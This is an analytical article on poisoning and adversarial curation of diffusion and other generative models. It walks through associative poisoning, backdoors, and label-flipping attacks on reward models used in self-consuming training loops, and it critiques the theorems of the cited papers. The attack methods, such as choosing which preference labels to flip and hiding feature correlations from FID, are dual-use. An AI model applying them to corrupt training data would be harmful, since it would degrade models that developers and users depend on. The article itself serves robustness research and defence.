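# How robust diffusion models are to poisoned and maliciously curated training data, and whether the findings apply to other generative models

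## What do these models learn from data, and where can an attacker interfere?

A generative model is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that learns from examples to produce new ones like them. Diffusion models, which are used in image generators such as Stable Diffusion, learn to remove noise from pictures. They make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. Developers collect training pictures from places where strangers can add or change content, and increasingly they also train on pictures that earlier models made and users selected as good. Both practices give outsiders some influence over what the next model learns. The less a limited amount of bad data, accidental or planted, changes a diffusion model's output, the more robust the model is.

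Behind any training set stands an unknown probability distribution, p_data, from which the examples came. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the mathematics of these systems, presents training as a search for parameters that bring the model's own distribution, p_model, as close as possible to p_data. "Close" means that some divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, is small. Generation then amounts to drawing samples from p_model. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average over the data:

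KL(p_data ‖ p_model) = E[log p_data(x) − log p_model(x)]

The first term does not depend on the model, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the average of log p_model(x) over the training examples. This is maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the model that gives the observed data the highest probability. The divergence becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a region where the data have some, so a model fitted this way has to give some probability to everything in its training distribution. That includes planted examples, because the objective does not distinguish them from legitimate ones.

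### How the four families learn

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave diffusion models their standard early form, known as the DDPM. Training takes a clean image x₀, picks a step t at random between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in random Gaussian noise n:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · n

The coefficient aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so the picture gradually disappears. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and outputs an estimate n̂ of the noise. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards, each time subtracting a scaled portion of the predicted noise and, except at the end, adding a little fresh noise. The network's training loss is the average squared error, E‖n − n̂(xₜ, t)‖², which is a reweighted version of a bound on the likelihood. When Ho and colleagues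 trained on the bound itself, the model's likelihood on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, was slightly better, but its images were worse, with an FID (explained below; lower is better) of 13.51 instead of 3.17.

A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a distribution q(z | x) over short codes z, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. The exact likelihood requires a sum over all possible codes, which no one can compute for a large network, so training maximises a lower bound on it:

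log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term on the right measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image from its code. The second keeps the codes close to a simple distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian, so that a code drawn from p(z) decodes into a plausible image. When different images have overlapping codes, the decoder that minimizes squared error outputs an average of them, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* attributes the blurriness of VAE images to this averaging.

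Generative adversarial networks (GANs) do without a likelihood. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the arrangement to counterfeiters and police. A generator G turns random noise z into images, and a discriminator D outputs the probability that an image came from the training data. Training alternates between the two, adjusting D to raise and G to lower the quantity

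E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator equals p_data / (p_data + p_model), and with that discriminator the GAN objective becomes twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus log 4. This divergence compares the data and model distributions with their average, and it stays finite where the KL divergence would be infinite. The generator's updates use only noise and the discriminator's outputs. Bad training data therefore affect the generator indirectly, by changing what the discriminator classifies as real.

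Normalizing flows, the classic form of flow-based models, use an invertible network f to map simple noise onto the data. Because every image x corresponds to exactly one noise vector z, the change-of-variables rule gives log p(x) as log p(z) plus the logarithm of the factor by which the inverse map stretches or squeezes space at x. Training maximises log p(x) directly. Flow matching, a later method, generalises the idea to a continuous transformation. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* classifies normalizing flows as having an exact likelihood, VAEs and diffusion models as having a bound or approximation, and GANs as having neither. This difference matters because the theory of dishonest curation in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) assumes that each new model maximises a likelihood.

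### From a web page or a click into the training set

Suppose someone posts a photograph with the caption "a brown dog on a beach". A developer's program copies both and, if the pair passes its filters, resizes the photograph and stores it with the caption. Each time the training program uses the pair, it adds noise to the photograph and adjusts the network to remove that noise, given the caption.

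An attacker using this route can tamper with either the image or its caption. Whoever uploads or hosts an image can paint something into it or change its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A false caption works on an unaltered image: a genuine photograph of a dog captioned "cat" pushes the model towards drawing dogs when someone asks for cats. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) lists four ways to introduce poisoned data. Three need no special access: taking part in open data collection, slipping samples into a crowdsourced collection, and releasing a tainted dataset for others to download. The fourth is insider or illicit access.

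The second route starts from the model's own output. A platform shows a user several images for one request, the user picks one, and the platform enlarges it and adds it to the data for the next model. Wei and Zhang name JourneyDB and Pika Labs as examples. Repeating this over several generations of models creates a self-consuming loop. Anyone with an account can interfere through the images they pick, without any image-editing skill.

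The same click can also produce a preference label, which records that the user preferred one image to another. If a user picks the second of three images, the platform can store two comparisons, second over first and second over third. A developer can use many such labels to fit a reward model, a network that estimates a score r(x) for how much users like image x. An attacker who flips a label changes which image is recorded as preferred without altering the images.

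The last place an attacker can interfere is the training code. Someone who can edit it can change the loss function so that the network learns an extra task alongside the advertised one. Mohus and colleagues regard such access as unrealistic in many cases, since developers often hand training to trusted providers who tightly secure their pipelines. That argument holds for outsiders, but it is weaker for the providers themselves and for anyone who publishes a pretrained model for others to build on.

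### What the attacker controls and knows

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Mohus and colleagues study an attacker who knows the dataset and can modify part of it, but doesn't know the model's design or how the victim will train it. These assumptions are modest and roughly describe someone who contributes to a public image collection.

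In a curation attack, the attacker chooses or rates a model's outputs dishonestly so that the data selected for the next round of training mislead it. The attacker controls some fraction φ of the choices, called the malicious share, and can pick only from what the model has already produced. In the idealised case, where each new model reproduces its curated data exactly, the attack can make existing kinds of image more or less common but cannot introduce a new kind. Unlike poisoning, it also requires the attacker to know the public's taste in order to vote against it. Wei and Zhang imagine a rival platform that shows the target's images to its own users, collects their comparisons and fits a reward model to them, assuming that both platforms' users have the same preferences. They also cap the share of labels that the rival can flip, because some dishonest picks will fail or never reach the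 training set.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a chosen signal, the trigger, sets off; without the trigger the model works normally. Writers disagree about what access an attacker needs to plant one. Mohus and colleagues state that all existing backdoor attacks on generative models need some control of training, either to alter the loss function or to pair corrupted inputs with corrupted outputs. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, an earlier survey of GANs and VAEs by Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021), counts any poisoning with a trigger as a backdoor, whether the attacker works through the data or the loss. The broader definition is more useful because it leaves open whether poisoned data alone can plant a backdoor, which should be tested by experiment.

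Deliberate poisoning differs from the ordinary errors in training data, which arise because web captions are often wrong and users often click carelessly. Statisticians call data contaminated when samples from another source replace a fraction ε of it, whether at random or deliberately, but the same fraction can have very different effects in the two cases. If one per cent of ten million captions are wrong by accident, the 100,000 errors are scattered over every subject, and for most words the correct captions vastly outnumber them. An attacker with only 1,000 false captions could put them all on a single uncommon word and outnumber the correct ones there. Mohus and colleagues cite similar evidence from language models, where roughly 250 planted documents are enough to manipulate a model, whatever the size of the model or the dataset. Image generators may not follow that pattern, but the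 percentage of bad data is clearly a poor guide to the danger when someone has chosen the bad data.

The same contrast appears in users' clicks. Users who pick images at random dilute the honest choices without shifting the selection in any particular direction, whereas the same number of users who always pick the image others would like least shift it away from what honest users want.

### Worse images, or good images of the wrong things

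An attack can lower the quality of a model's output, or it can leave the quality intact and change what the output shows. Sun and colleagues made roughly this distinction in 2021, separating attacks that yield the intended samples at low quality from attacks that yield different samples altogether, such as shoes from a portrait generator. Shoes in place of faces are easy to spot, but subtler changes are harder, and associative poisoning, which Mohus and colleagues propose, shows how subtle they can be.

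The attack changes how often two features occur together without changing how often each occurs overall. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 faces, half are smiling and half have glasses, with 250 faces in each of the four combinations. The attacker adds glasses to 100 smiling faces that had none and removes them from 100 unsmiling faces that had them. Half the faces still smile and half still have glasses, so checking either feature alone would not reveal the change. But the share of smiling faces with glasses has risen from 50 to 70 per cent, and the correlation between the features from 0 to 0.4. A model that learns this set faithfully will generate sharp, attractive faces that reproduce the false association. Mohus and colleagues ran attacks of this type on a GAN and a diffusion model, and the associations in the output shifted significantly while the FID stayed comparable.

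FID stands for Fréchet Inception Distance, the standard score for image generators, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. To compute it, one passes a set of reference images and a set of generated images through Inception, a network built to classify objects in photographs, and records 2,048 internal numbers, or features, for each image. One then takes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set, with subscript 1 for the reference and 2 for the generated images:

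FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

The first term compares the average features of the two sets, and the second compares how the features vary, individually and together (Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). Both terms are zero when the two sets have the same means and covariances.

FID responds to changes in content, but it can miss small or well-chosen ones. When Heusel and colleagues degraded images in stages with noise, blur and black rectangles, or mixed ImageNet photographs of other objects into a set of celebrity faces, FID rose steadily in every case. However, as Lee and Kim (2026) write in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, the score indicates that two distributions differ but not where. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about two million distinct entries, so a new link between smiles and glasses may barely change the score, especially because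 Inception learned its features to tell objects apart.

The score also depends on the choice of reference images. Ho and colleagues computed their score of 3.17 against the training set, which they describe as standard practice. The score was 5.24 against held-out test images. If a poisoned training set also serves as the reference, a model gets a better score for reproducing the poison accurately.

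FID can also get worse when individual images get better. Lee and Kim found that more denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 raise ImageReward, an automatic score of the quality of individual images, but worsen FID against the COCO photographs. They traced two thirds of the increase in FID to a single direction in feature space, running from cluttered scenes to pictures of one simple object, so the increase mostly reflected a change in what the images showed. Curation by honest users can have a similar effect, because picking the images they like moves the model away from the original photographs, and FID may then rise even though users are happier. Experiments on curation therefore need to report the average reward of the outputs alongside FID, and experiments on false associations need to count the features themselves.

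## What does theory predict when malicious users help choose the training data?

Theorists who study curation also track average reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) sets out the basic theory for a platform whose users are all honest. Wei and Zhang then added malicious users. Both papers derive how the generator's distribution over images changes as the self-consuming loop repeats.

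### When every user is honest

Each round begins with the current generator, pₜ, which produces K images independently. A user picks one of them, and the chance of picking image xₖ is

P(xₖ) = exp(r(xₖ)) / [exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_K))]

This is Luce's choice rule, a standard model of human choice. If an image's weight is exp(r(x)), honest users in this model pick an image of weight 3 over an image of weight 1 three times out of four, so they sometimes pick the image they like less. The developer then fits the next generator, pₜ₊₁, to the picked images by maximum likelihood. Ferbach and colleagues assume that the generator can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one, in which case pₜ₊₁ is exactly the distribution of the picked images.

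How much more common an image becomes depends on its rivals. The factor equals K times the chance that a user picks it over K − 1 random images from the same generator. A chance cannot exceed 1, so no image can become more than K times as common in one round. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, shows four images for each request, which caps the factor at four. When users choose from very many images, the total weight on offer comes close to K times the average weight, and the update simplifies to

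pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)]

where E is the average over images from pₜ. An image with twice the average weight becomes twice as common.

After t such rounds, the probability of an image is its original probability times exp(t · r(x)), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Ferbach and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) leads to the same formula. In RLHF, a developer trains the generator to score highly on a reward model, with a penalty of strength β for departing from the original generator. Running t rounds of picking and retraining corresponds to β = 1/t, so the implicit penalty weakens with every round. The users' picks thus have the same effect as training on a reward, even though the developer never sees or trains on one.

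The average weight of the next generator's images is E[exp(2r)] / E[exp(r)]. Subtracting the old average leaves a rise of Var[exp(r)] / E[exp(r)], where Var is the variance. A variance is never negative, so the average never falls, and it stops rising only when every image the generator produces has the same reward. For smaller K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the rise is at least

(K − 1)/K · Var[exp(r)] / exp(r*)

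where r* is the highest reward that the first generator's images reach.

The average weight could rise every round and still level off below the maximum if the increases shrank too fast. Ferbach and colleagues rule this out by showing that the share of images with rewards near the top never falls. While the average weight stays at least a fixed distance below the maximum, those images keep the variance above a fixed floor, so each round raises the average by at least a fixed amount. This can happen only a finite number of times before the average comes within that distance of the maximum.

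If the first generator assigns nonzero probability to the highest reward level, later generators converge to the first generator's distribution restricted to that level. Suppose users like sunsets best and like all sunsets equally, and 1 per cent of the first generator's images are sunsets. Eventually the generator produces only sunsets, as varied as the sunsets it produced at the start. Honest curation alone therefore reduces diversity, so a narrow range of images is not evidence of malice.

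### Adding a malicious share

In Wei and Zhang's version, malicious users make a fraction φ of the picks. They follow the same choice rule, but with an adversarial reward r̃ in place of r. When users choose from very many images, the next generator is a mixture of what each group would produce alone:

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · [(1 − φ) · exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)] + φ · exp(r̃(x)) / E[exp(r̃)]]

To see what honest users get, multiply both sides by exp(r(x)) and add up over all images. The honest picks contribute (1 − φ) · E[exp(2r)] / E[exp(r)], and the malicious picks contribute φ · E[exp(r) · exp(r̃)] / E[exp(r̃)]. Subtracting the old average, E[exp(r)], gives the exact change:

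change in E[exp(r)] = (1 − φ) · Var[exp(r)] / E[exp(r)] + φ · Cov[exp(r), exp(r̃)] / E[exp(r̃)]

The covariance, Cov, is positive if malicious users tend to favour the images that honest users like, and negative if they tend to favour those that honest users dislike. Random clicks have zero covariance, so they slow the rise in the average but cannot reverse it. The average can fall only if the covariance is negative and the malicious term outweighs the honest one. Wei and Zhang base their attack algorithms on this result, choosing which preference labels to flip to make the covariance as negative as possible.

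### An example with two kinds of image

The following example, like the later calculations in this section, is original arithmetic and does not come from the papers. A generator makes only landscapes and portraits. Honest users give landscapes a weight of 3 and portraits a weight of 1, and malicious users reverse the two. If s is the share of landscapes, the average honest weight is 1 + 2s and the average malicious weight is 3 − 2s. With very many images to choose from, the share in the next round is

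new s = s · [3(1 − φ) / (1 + 2s) + φ / (3 − 2s)]

A mixture stops changing when the bracket equals 1, which happens at s = 1.5 − 2φ. That value lies between 0 and 1 only when φ is between 0.25 and 0.75, so there are three outcomes:

- With φ below 0.25, landscapes still take over completely, as they would with no attackers.
- With φ between 0.25 and 0.75, the share of landscapes settles at 1.5 − 2φ, whatever mixture the generator started with.
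- With φ above 0.75, landscapes vanish.

The covariance is −4s(1 − s), which is negative for every mixture of the two kinds and doesn't depend on φ. Negative covariance therefore allows the attack to succeed but doesn't guarantee it. The direction of change also depends on the starting point. When 40 per cent of picks are malicious, the share of landscapes settles at 70 per cent. A generator that starts with equal shares of the two kinds improves for honest users, whose average weight rises from 2 to 2.4. One that starts with 90 per cent landscapes gets worse for them, and their average weight falls from 2.8 to 2.4.

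Malicious users can keep a minority kind of image from disappearing because they gain influence as it becomes rare. When portraits have almost disappeared, the honest picks alone would cut their share to a third of its current level in the next round, while the malicious picks alone would triple it. The two effects balance at φ = 0.25. This requires a selection large enough that a malicious user can nearly always find a portrait. With only two images per request, landscapes take over if φ is below 0.5 and vanish if it is above. With Midjourney's four images, landscapes take over below 0.375 and vanish above 0.625. In this example, showing fewer options therefore makes a platform harder for a minority to sabotage, but honest users also take longer to get what they want.

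These thresholds do not carry over to other preferences. Suppose honest users barely prefer landscapes, with weights of 1.02 for landscapes and 1 for portraits, while malicious users keep their strong preference for portraits. With very many images to choose from, malicious users who make just 3 per cent of the picks can eliminate landscapes. Honest users lose very little, since they hardly care which kind they get, but the content of the output changes completely, and a developer who monitored only average reward would miss the change.

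### How far the covariance test can be trusted

For a selection of any size, Wei and Zhang give bounds in place of the exact formula. Their Lemma 3.3 states that the change in E[exp(r)] is at least

(K − 1)/K · {(1 − φ) · Var[exp(r)] / exp(r_max) + φ · Cov[exp(r), exp(r̃)] / exp(r̃_min)}

where "max" and "min" mark the highest and lowest rewards among the generator's images. The upper bound has the same form with r_min in place of r_max and r̃_max in place of r̃_min.

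These bounds are wrong when the covariance is positive. Dividing a positive number by the smallest possible weight gives the largest possible result, which cannot be a lower bound. The proof in the paper's appendix derives a bound with exp(r̃_max) for positive covariance, but then gives exp(r̃_min) for both cases.

The error can be large. Suppose there are equal shares of landscapes and portraits, with honest weights of 3 and 1, and the malicious users have exactly the same taste as the honest users, so that r̃ = r. With φ = 0.9 and very many images to choose from, the variance and the covariance both equal 1. The true rise is the variance divided by the average weight, or 1/2. The printed lower bound is 0.1/3 + 0.9/1, or about 0.93, which is above the true rise. The printed upper bound is 0.1/1 + 0.9/3 = 0.4, which is below both the true rise and the printed lower bound. Exchanging r̃_min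 and r̃_max when the covariance is positive gives bounds of 0.33 and 1, which contain the true rise.

Even with the correction, the lemma can fail when users choose among only a few images. The proof compares images in pairs and replaces a varying denominator with its largest or smallest value. That step is valid only if every pair's contribution has the same sign, but a positive covariance guarantees only that the contributions are positive on average. For example, if three equally common kinds of image have honest weights of 4, 1 and 3 and malicious weights of 1, 2 and 9, the covariance is 1/3. But when users choose between two images and φ is 0.9, the average honest weight falls slightly, from 2.67 to 2.65. The sign of the covariance determines the malicious users' effect only in the limit where users choose among many images.

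Wei and Zhang also state that the expected reward converges to its maximum when the covariance is positive. This does not follow, even with very many choices, because the covariance is an average over all images and can be positive while malicious users make the best ones rarer. Suppose a generator's output is 1 per cent castles, 79 per cent gardens and 20 per cent car parks. Honest users give them weights of 6, 5 and 2, malicious users give them weights of 1, 40 and 38, and each group makes half the picks. The covariance is positive in every round, and the average honest weight rises from 4.41. But castles, which honest users like most, become rarer each round and eventually disappear, so the average approaches 5 rather than the maximum of 6. Ferbach and colleagues' proof avoids this problem because it covers only honest users, who never make the best images rarer.

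An attacker can therefore suppress a single subject while both the covariance and the average reward look normal. The covariance is still a useful guide to attacks that try to spoil the whole output, the goal Wei and Zhang study.

### Mixing in real data

Most developers would not train on picked images alone, so both papers consider a training set with one part real data to λ parts picked images, which makes real data 1/(1 + λ) of the total. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with honest users, the average weight stays above its value in the real data, provided the real images differ in reward. They also show that the generator stays close to the real data if λ is less than 1/(K − 1).

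Wei and Zhang's Lemma 3.4 extends the analysis to a constant malicious share. In the long run, it states, the average weight is at least

E_data[exp(r)] + φ(1 + λ) · Cov_min

where E_data is the average over the real data and Cov_min is the lowest covariance in any round. The derivation contains two slips. It drops the division by E[exp(r̃)] that appears in the exact formula. Adding a constant to r̃ leaves every malicious pick unchanged but multiplies the covariance, so if the covariance is positive, the printed bound can promise any improvement at all. The proof also adds up a series whose terms total λ and reports the total as 1 + λ. With both slips corrected, and very many images to choose from, the bound becomes E_data[exp(r)] plus φλ times the lowest value of Cov[exp(r), exp(r̃)] / E[exp(r̃)].

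When the covariance is negative, this minimum lies below the real data's average, and the lemma no longer guarantees an improvement. Wei and Zhang infer that adding real data is not a sufficient defence. That is fair if the aim is to deliver what honest users prefer, but the lemma does not show that real data offer no protection. It gives only a lower bound, so the outcome could still be good.

Real images make up 1/(1 + λ) of each new training set, so whatever the attackers do, every kind of image keeps at least that fraction of its share in the real data. If half the training set is real, an attack can at most halve the frequency of any subject. Ferbach and colleagues' proof that the generator stays close to the real data also still holds when some users are malicious, because it relies only on the fact that picking can't make any image more than K times as common. With four images per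 request and picks making up a sixth of the training set, no kind of image can ever exceed 2.5 times its share in the real data, even if every user is malicious.

The table uses the earlier example of landscapes and portraits. Honest users give landscapes a weight of 3 and portraits a weight of 1, and malicious users do the reverse. The table shows the long-run share of landscapes when the two kinds of image are equally common at the start and in the real data.

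| Malicious share φ | Picks only, very many options | Picks only, four options | Half picks and half real data, very many options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 90% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 38% |

Real data pull every result towards the original 50 per cent. This limits the influence of both attackers and honest users. Even with no attackers, landscapes reach only 68 per cent. At φ = 0.4 the covariance is negative, yet honest users still end up slightly better off than with the real data alone. Whether to add real data therefore depends on which would be worse, a generator that does not reflect its users' preferences or one that attackers can steer.

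### Users who disagree with one another

Dividing users into an honest group with one taste and a malicious group with another is a strong simplification. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) lets tastes vary by adding a random deviation to each image's reward. Users then pick image x with probability proportional to exp(r(x) + ε), where r(x) is the reward and ε is the deviation. The paper studies four cases, with a finite or unlimited number of options and with or without a fixed reference distribution, such as real data, mixed into the training set.

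Without reference data, the generator again converges to the images with the highest weight, once the deviations have been averaged out. But a small change to the reward can produce a completely different generator. For example, if two kinds of image have weights of 1.02 and 1, the first kind takes over completely. Swapping the weights is a tiny change, but it makes the second kind take over instead. An attacker may therefore need very little influence when two popular subjects have nearly equal weights.

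Reference data can remove this instability. For a finite selection, Zhao and colleagues prove that the generator converges to the same endpoint from any start, at a geometric rate, if the reference share exceeds 1 − 1/K. Small changes in reward then cause only proportionately small changes in the output. The condition is the same as Ferbach and colleagues' requirement that λ be less than 1/(K − 1). It requires reference data to make up more than half the training set when users choose between two images, and more than three quarters when they choose among four. Meeting the condition is sufficient for stability, but a smaller share may also work.

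This does not prove robustness to organised malice, because Zhao and colleagues draw the deviation separately for each image on offer, as if a different person rated each one. A malicious user applies the same adversarial taste to the whole selection. Disagreement is easier to withstand when it is scattered at random than when the same amount is concentrated in one group. In the landscape example with very many options and no real data, spreading the adversarial ratings independently across images would average the two sets of weights, to 3 − 2φ for landscapes and 1 + 2φ for portraits. Landscapes would then take over whenever φ was below 0.5, whereas φ has to stay below 0.25 when the same ratings come from dedicated malicious users.

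### Models that train on each other's output

A generator's training data may also include images that other companies' generators made. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyse two models that each train on real data, unfiltered synthetic data and synthetic data that users picked. Either model can generate both kinds of synthetic data. The two might be rival image generators, or an image generator and a captioning model that supply each other with training examples.

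Zhang and colleagues first prove that such a pair settles at a single stable point if real data make up a large enough fraction of both models' training sets. The proof depends on how strongly a change in the models alters their next training data. More real data weaken this effect, and once it falls below a certain strength, each round brings the pair closer to the stable point. The result requires a strongly convex loss, which is roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The loss of a large neural network does not have this shape, although Zhang and colleagues report that their findings held up in experiments where the assumptions fail.

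They then examine how using slightly more curated data for one model affects the average reward at the stable point. For an isolated model with honest users, more curation always raises this reward. With two models, the effect can be smaller or even reversed. Curation changes the first model's output, which changes the second model's training data, and the second model's output then feeds back into the first. If the second model changes in a way that the first model's users dislike, the loss from this indirect effect can exceed the direct gain.

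Honest curation can therefore reduce reward, so a falling reward does not prove sabotage. Attackers could also exploit the connection between models indirectly. Someone who cannot vote on a well-guarded platform could vote on a less guarded one whose images end up in the first platform's training data. Zhang and colleagues do not model malicious users, so the strength of such an attack is unknown.

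### Preferences that change with the output

All of these theories treat users' tastes as fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead models tastes that drift towards whatever the generator currently produces. It describes each image by a list of features, such as colour or subject, and each user population by a list of how much it values those features. An image's reward measures how well the two lists match. After every round, users' preferences move part of the way towards the average features of the new generator's output.

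If the developer trains only on picked images, the process can settle permanently on any single image, or kind of image, so that the generator produces nothing else and users have come to prefer it. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in" and describe the winner as the one that holds an initial advantage. However, their theorem applies only if the winner already accounts for more than three quarters of the output, and often the threshold is higher. Users' preferences must also already be close to the winner's features. If the kinds of image have unrelated features, users choose among four images and the sharpness of their choices, τ, is set to 1, the required share is about 89 per cent. The theorem leaves open whether a small early lead would also lead to lock-in.

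Even so, lock-in can make the effects of a temporary attack last. With fixed preferences, honest users can undo the damage once the attackers leave. If a malicious campaign cuts landscapes to 1 per cent and then stops, honest users with weights of 3 for landscapes and 1 for portraits, choosing from very many images, bring landscapes back to 71 per cent in five rounds. This assumes an unlimited supply of images. In a finite training set, landscapes could disappear altogether, and users could not bring them back by picking. If preferences also drift, a campaign that lasts long enough to meet the theorem's conditions would leave users wanting the portraits that the attackers promoted, and the generator would keep making them after the attackers left.

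Mixing in enough reference data prevents this, because the generator and its users then reach the same endpoint from any starting point. However, this may take a great deal of reference data. The proof bounds how much one round of picking can magnify a difference between two generators, and at τ = 1 the bound is about 139. An argument that relies on this bound alone works only if picked images make up less than 1 per cent of the training set. The true requirement is probably much milder, since the bound allows for the worst case at every step.

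## Do attacks on curation succeed against diffusion models in experiments?

Wei and Zhang tested their attack on small diffusion models, which they retrained for several rounds on a selection of the models' own output. The models drifted towards images that the simulated users disliked. But "20 per cent" in these experiments is not the same quantity as φ in the theory, so the experiments tested a somewhat different attack from the one the theory describes.

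### How the attacker chooses which labels to flip

The attacker fits a reward model R to honest users' comparisons of the target platform's images. Flipping some of the preference labels and fitting again gives a second reward model, R̃. The attacker looks for the flips that minimise

Cov[exp(R), exp(R̃)] + α · dist(R, R̃)

while flipping at most a fraction κ of the labels. The covariance term steers R̃ towards images that honest users dislike. The distance term measures how much the two models' scores differ, and Wei and Zhang include it to make the attack harder to spot. The weight α sets how much the attacker cares about that. The two terms conflict, because a model that reverses people's taste cannot also give similar scores.

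Trying every set of flips is infeasible. With 1,000 pairs and 200 flips, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ possible sets, and testing each one requires training a new reward model. Wei and Zhang therefore use several shortcuts.

The gradient method lets each label change by a fraction instead of flipping completely. Calculus then gives the effect of a small label change on the fitted reward model:

dθ̃/dδ = −H⁻¹ · d(∇L)/dδ

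Here θ̃ stands for the parameters of R̃, δ for the label changes, L for the training loss and H for the matrix of its second derivatives. The attacker adjusts δ step by step to lower the objective, then fully flips the labels with the largest changes. Because of H, this takes a lot of computation for large reward models. Rounding the fractions to whole flips may also weaken the attack. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a theoretical study of preference tuning, notes that even a single flip's effect on the final model is hard to predict.

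The reward-based heuristics need no gradients. One flips the pairs whose two scores under R differ most. The other flips the pairs that contain the most extreme scores, high or low.

The Pareto search generates many random sets of flips and records the covariance and the distance for each. It discards a set if another is better on one measure and no worse on the other. The remaining sets form the Pareto front, from which Wei and Zhang chose the one with the lowest sum of the two measures. Whichever method the attacker uses, they start over every round because the target's images keep changing.

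### Twenty per cent of labels or of users?

The algorithm that Wei and Zhang ran labels pairs of generated images according to the honest reward, and the attack flips 20 per cent of those labels. A single reward model, trained on the partly flipped labels, then selects all the images for the next round, so honest users influence the selection only through the labels that the attacker left alone. The malicious share φ does not appear in the algorithm. Some figure captions mention "20% malicious data", which could suggest malicious users, but the main text and the algorithm both apply the percentage to pairs.

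Reversing a fifth of the labels in the CIFAR-10 experiment did more damage than a fifth of the users being malicious would have done, according to a calculation from the choice rule that the paper does not make. Honest users like airplanes best, by one point of reward over the next class, so when choosing between two images they would pick an airplane over anything else at least 73 per cent of the time. If a fifth of the users were malicious and never picked airplanes, airplanes would still win at least 58 per cent of those comparisons and would gradually take over. With very many images to choose from, airplanes would still end up as at least two thirds of the output. In the experiment, they lost out. The reversed labels could do more damage because the attacker chose which comparisons to reverse, and the reward model trained on those labels was then used to score every image.

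The experiments therefore test poisoning of a reward model that selects training data. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) studies a similar attack, in which fake or compromised accounts contribute false comparisons. Its attacker tries to promote or demote particular outcomes under a reward model trained once, while Wei and Zhang's tries to turn the whole ranking against users' preferences over repeated retraining.

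### What happened over repeated rounds

In each round, a DDPM generated 50,000 images, the reward model kept 25,000, and the next DDPM trained on those. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, numbered from 0 (airplanes) to 9 (trucks). Wei and Zhang involved no real users. They set the reward to 10 minus the class number, using a classifier with 92.79 per cent accuracy to recognise the class.

With honest labels, the models produced more and more airplanes and the average reward rose steadily. Under the gradient attack, the average reward fell round after round, and the models came to produce mostly horses, ships and trucks, the least popular classes. Results were similar on CIFAR-100, where the reward for each of the 100 classes was 100 minus the class number, and the attack moved the output towards classes 60 to 99. The rewards were noisier on this dataset because its classifier was right only 72.63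 per cent of the time.

As a control, Wei and Zhang flipped 20 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. In the main run, the average reward rose slightly and then fluctuated, and the model still made a reasonable number of airplanes and automobiles. In a second run the reward kept rising in the later rounds, and in a third it declined throughout. Random errors do not systematically favour unpopular images, so the third run suggests that chance in sampling and training can push the average down for several rounds. For the gradient attack without real data, Wei and Zhang show only one run on each image dataset. The reward clearly declined on both datasets, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but repeated runs would be needed to measure how much of the decline came from the choice of flips.

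The images stayed recognisable, and Wei and Zhang judge that their quality did not fall significantly, though they base this on sample images and report no FID. The attack changed the mix of subjects, so it belongs with those that produce good images of the wrong subjects.

### Which way of choosing flips works best?

Wei and Zhang also compared the methods after a single round on CIFAR-10, again with 20 per cent of pairs flipped. The last column of the table is a calculation from their figures. It assumes that the first model made all ten classes equally often, which gives a starting average of 5.5.

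| How labels were chosen for flipping | Average reward after one round | Share of the honest gain cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 6.36 | – |
| Gradient, attacker and target use different reward models | 5.65 | 83% |
| Gradient, same reward model | 5.60 | 89% |
| Largest difference in score | 5.60 | 89% |
| Most extreme score | 5.56 | 93% |
| Pareto search | 5.47 | 103% |

One round of attack mostly cancelled the honest users' influence without reversing it. For the largest-difference heuristic, this can be explained by counting pairs. If the classes are equally common, exactly 20 per cent of random pairs lie six or more places apart in the ranking. After the attacker flips the labels on all of these pairs, each of the five most popular classes wins against five of the other nine, and each of the five least popular wins against four. A reward model fitted to those labels therefore gives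 airplanes and trucks almost the same score.

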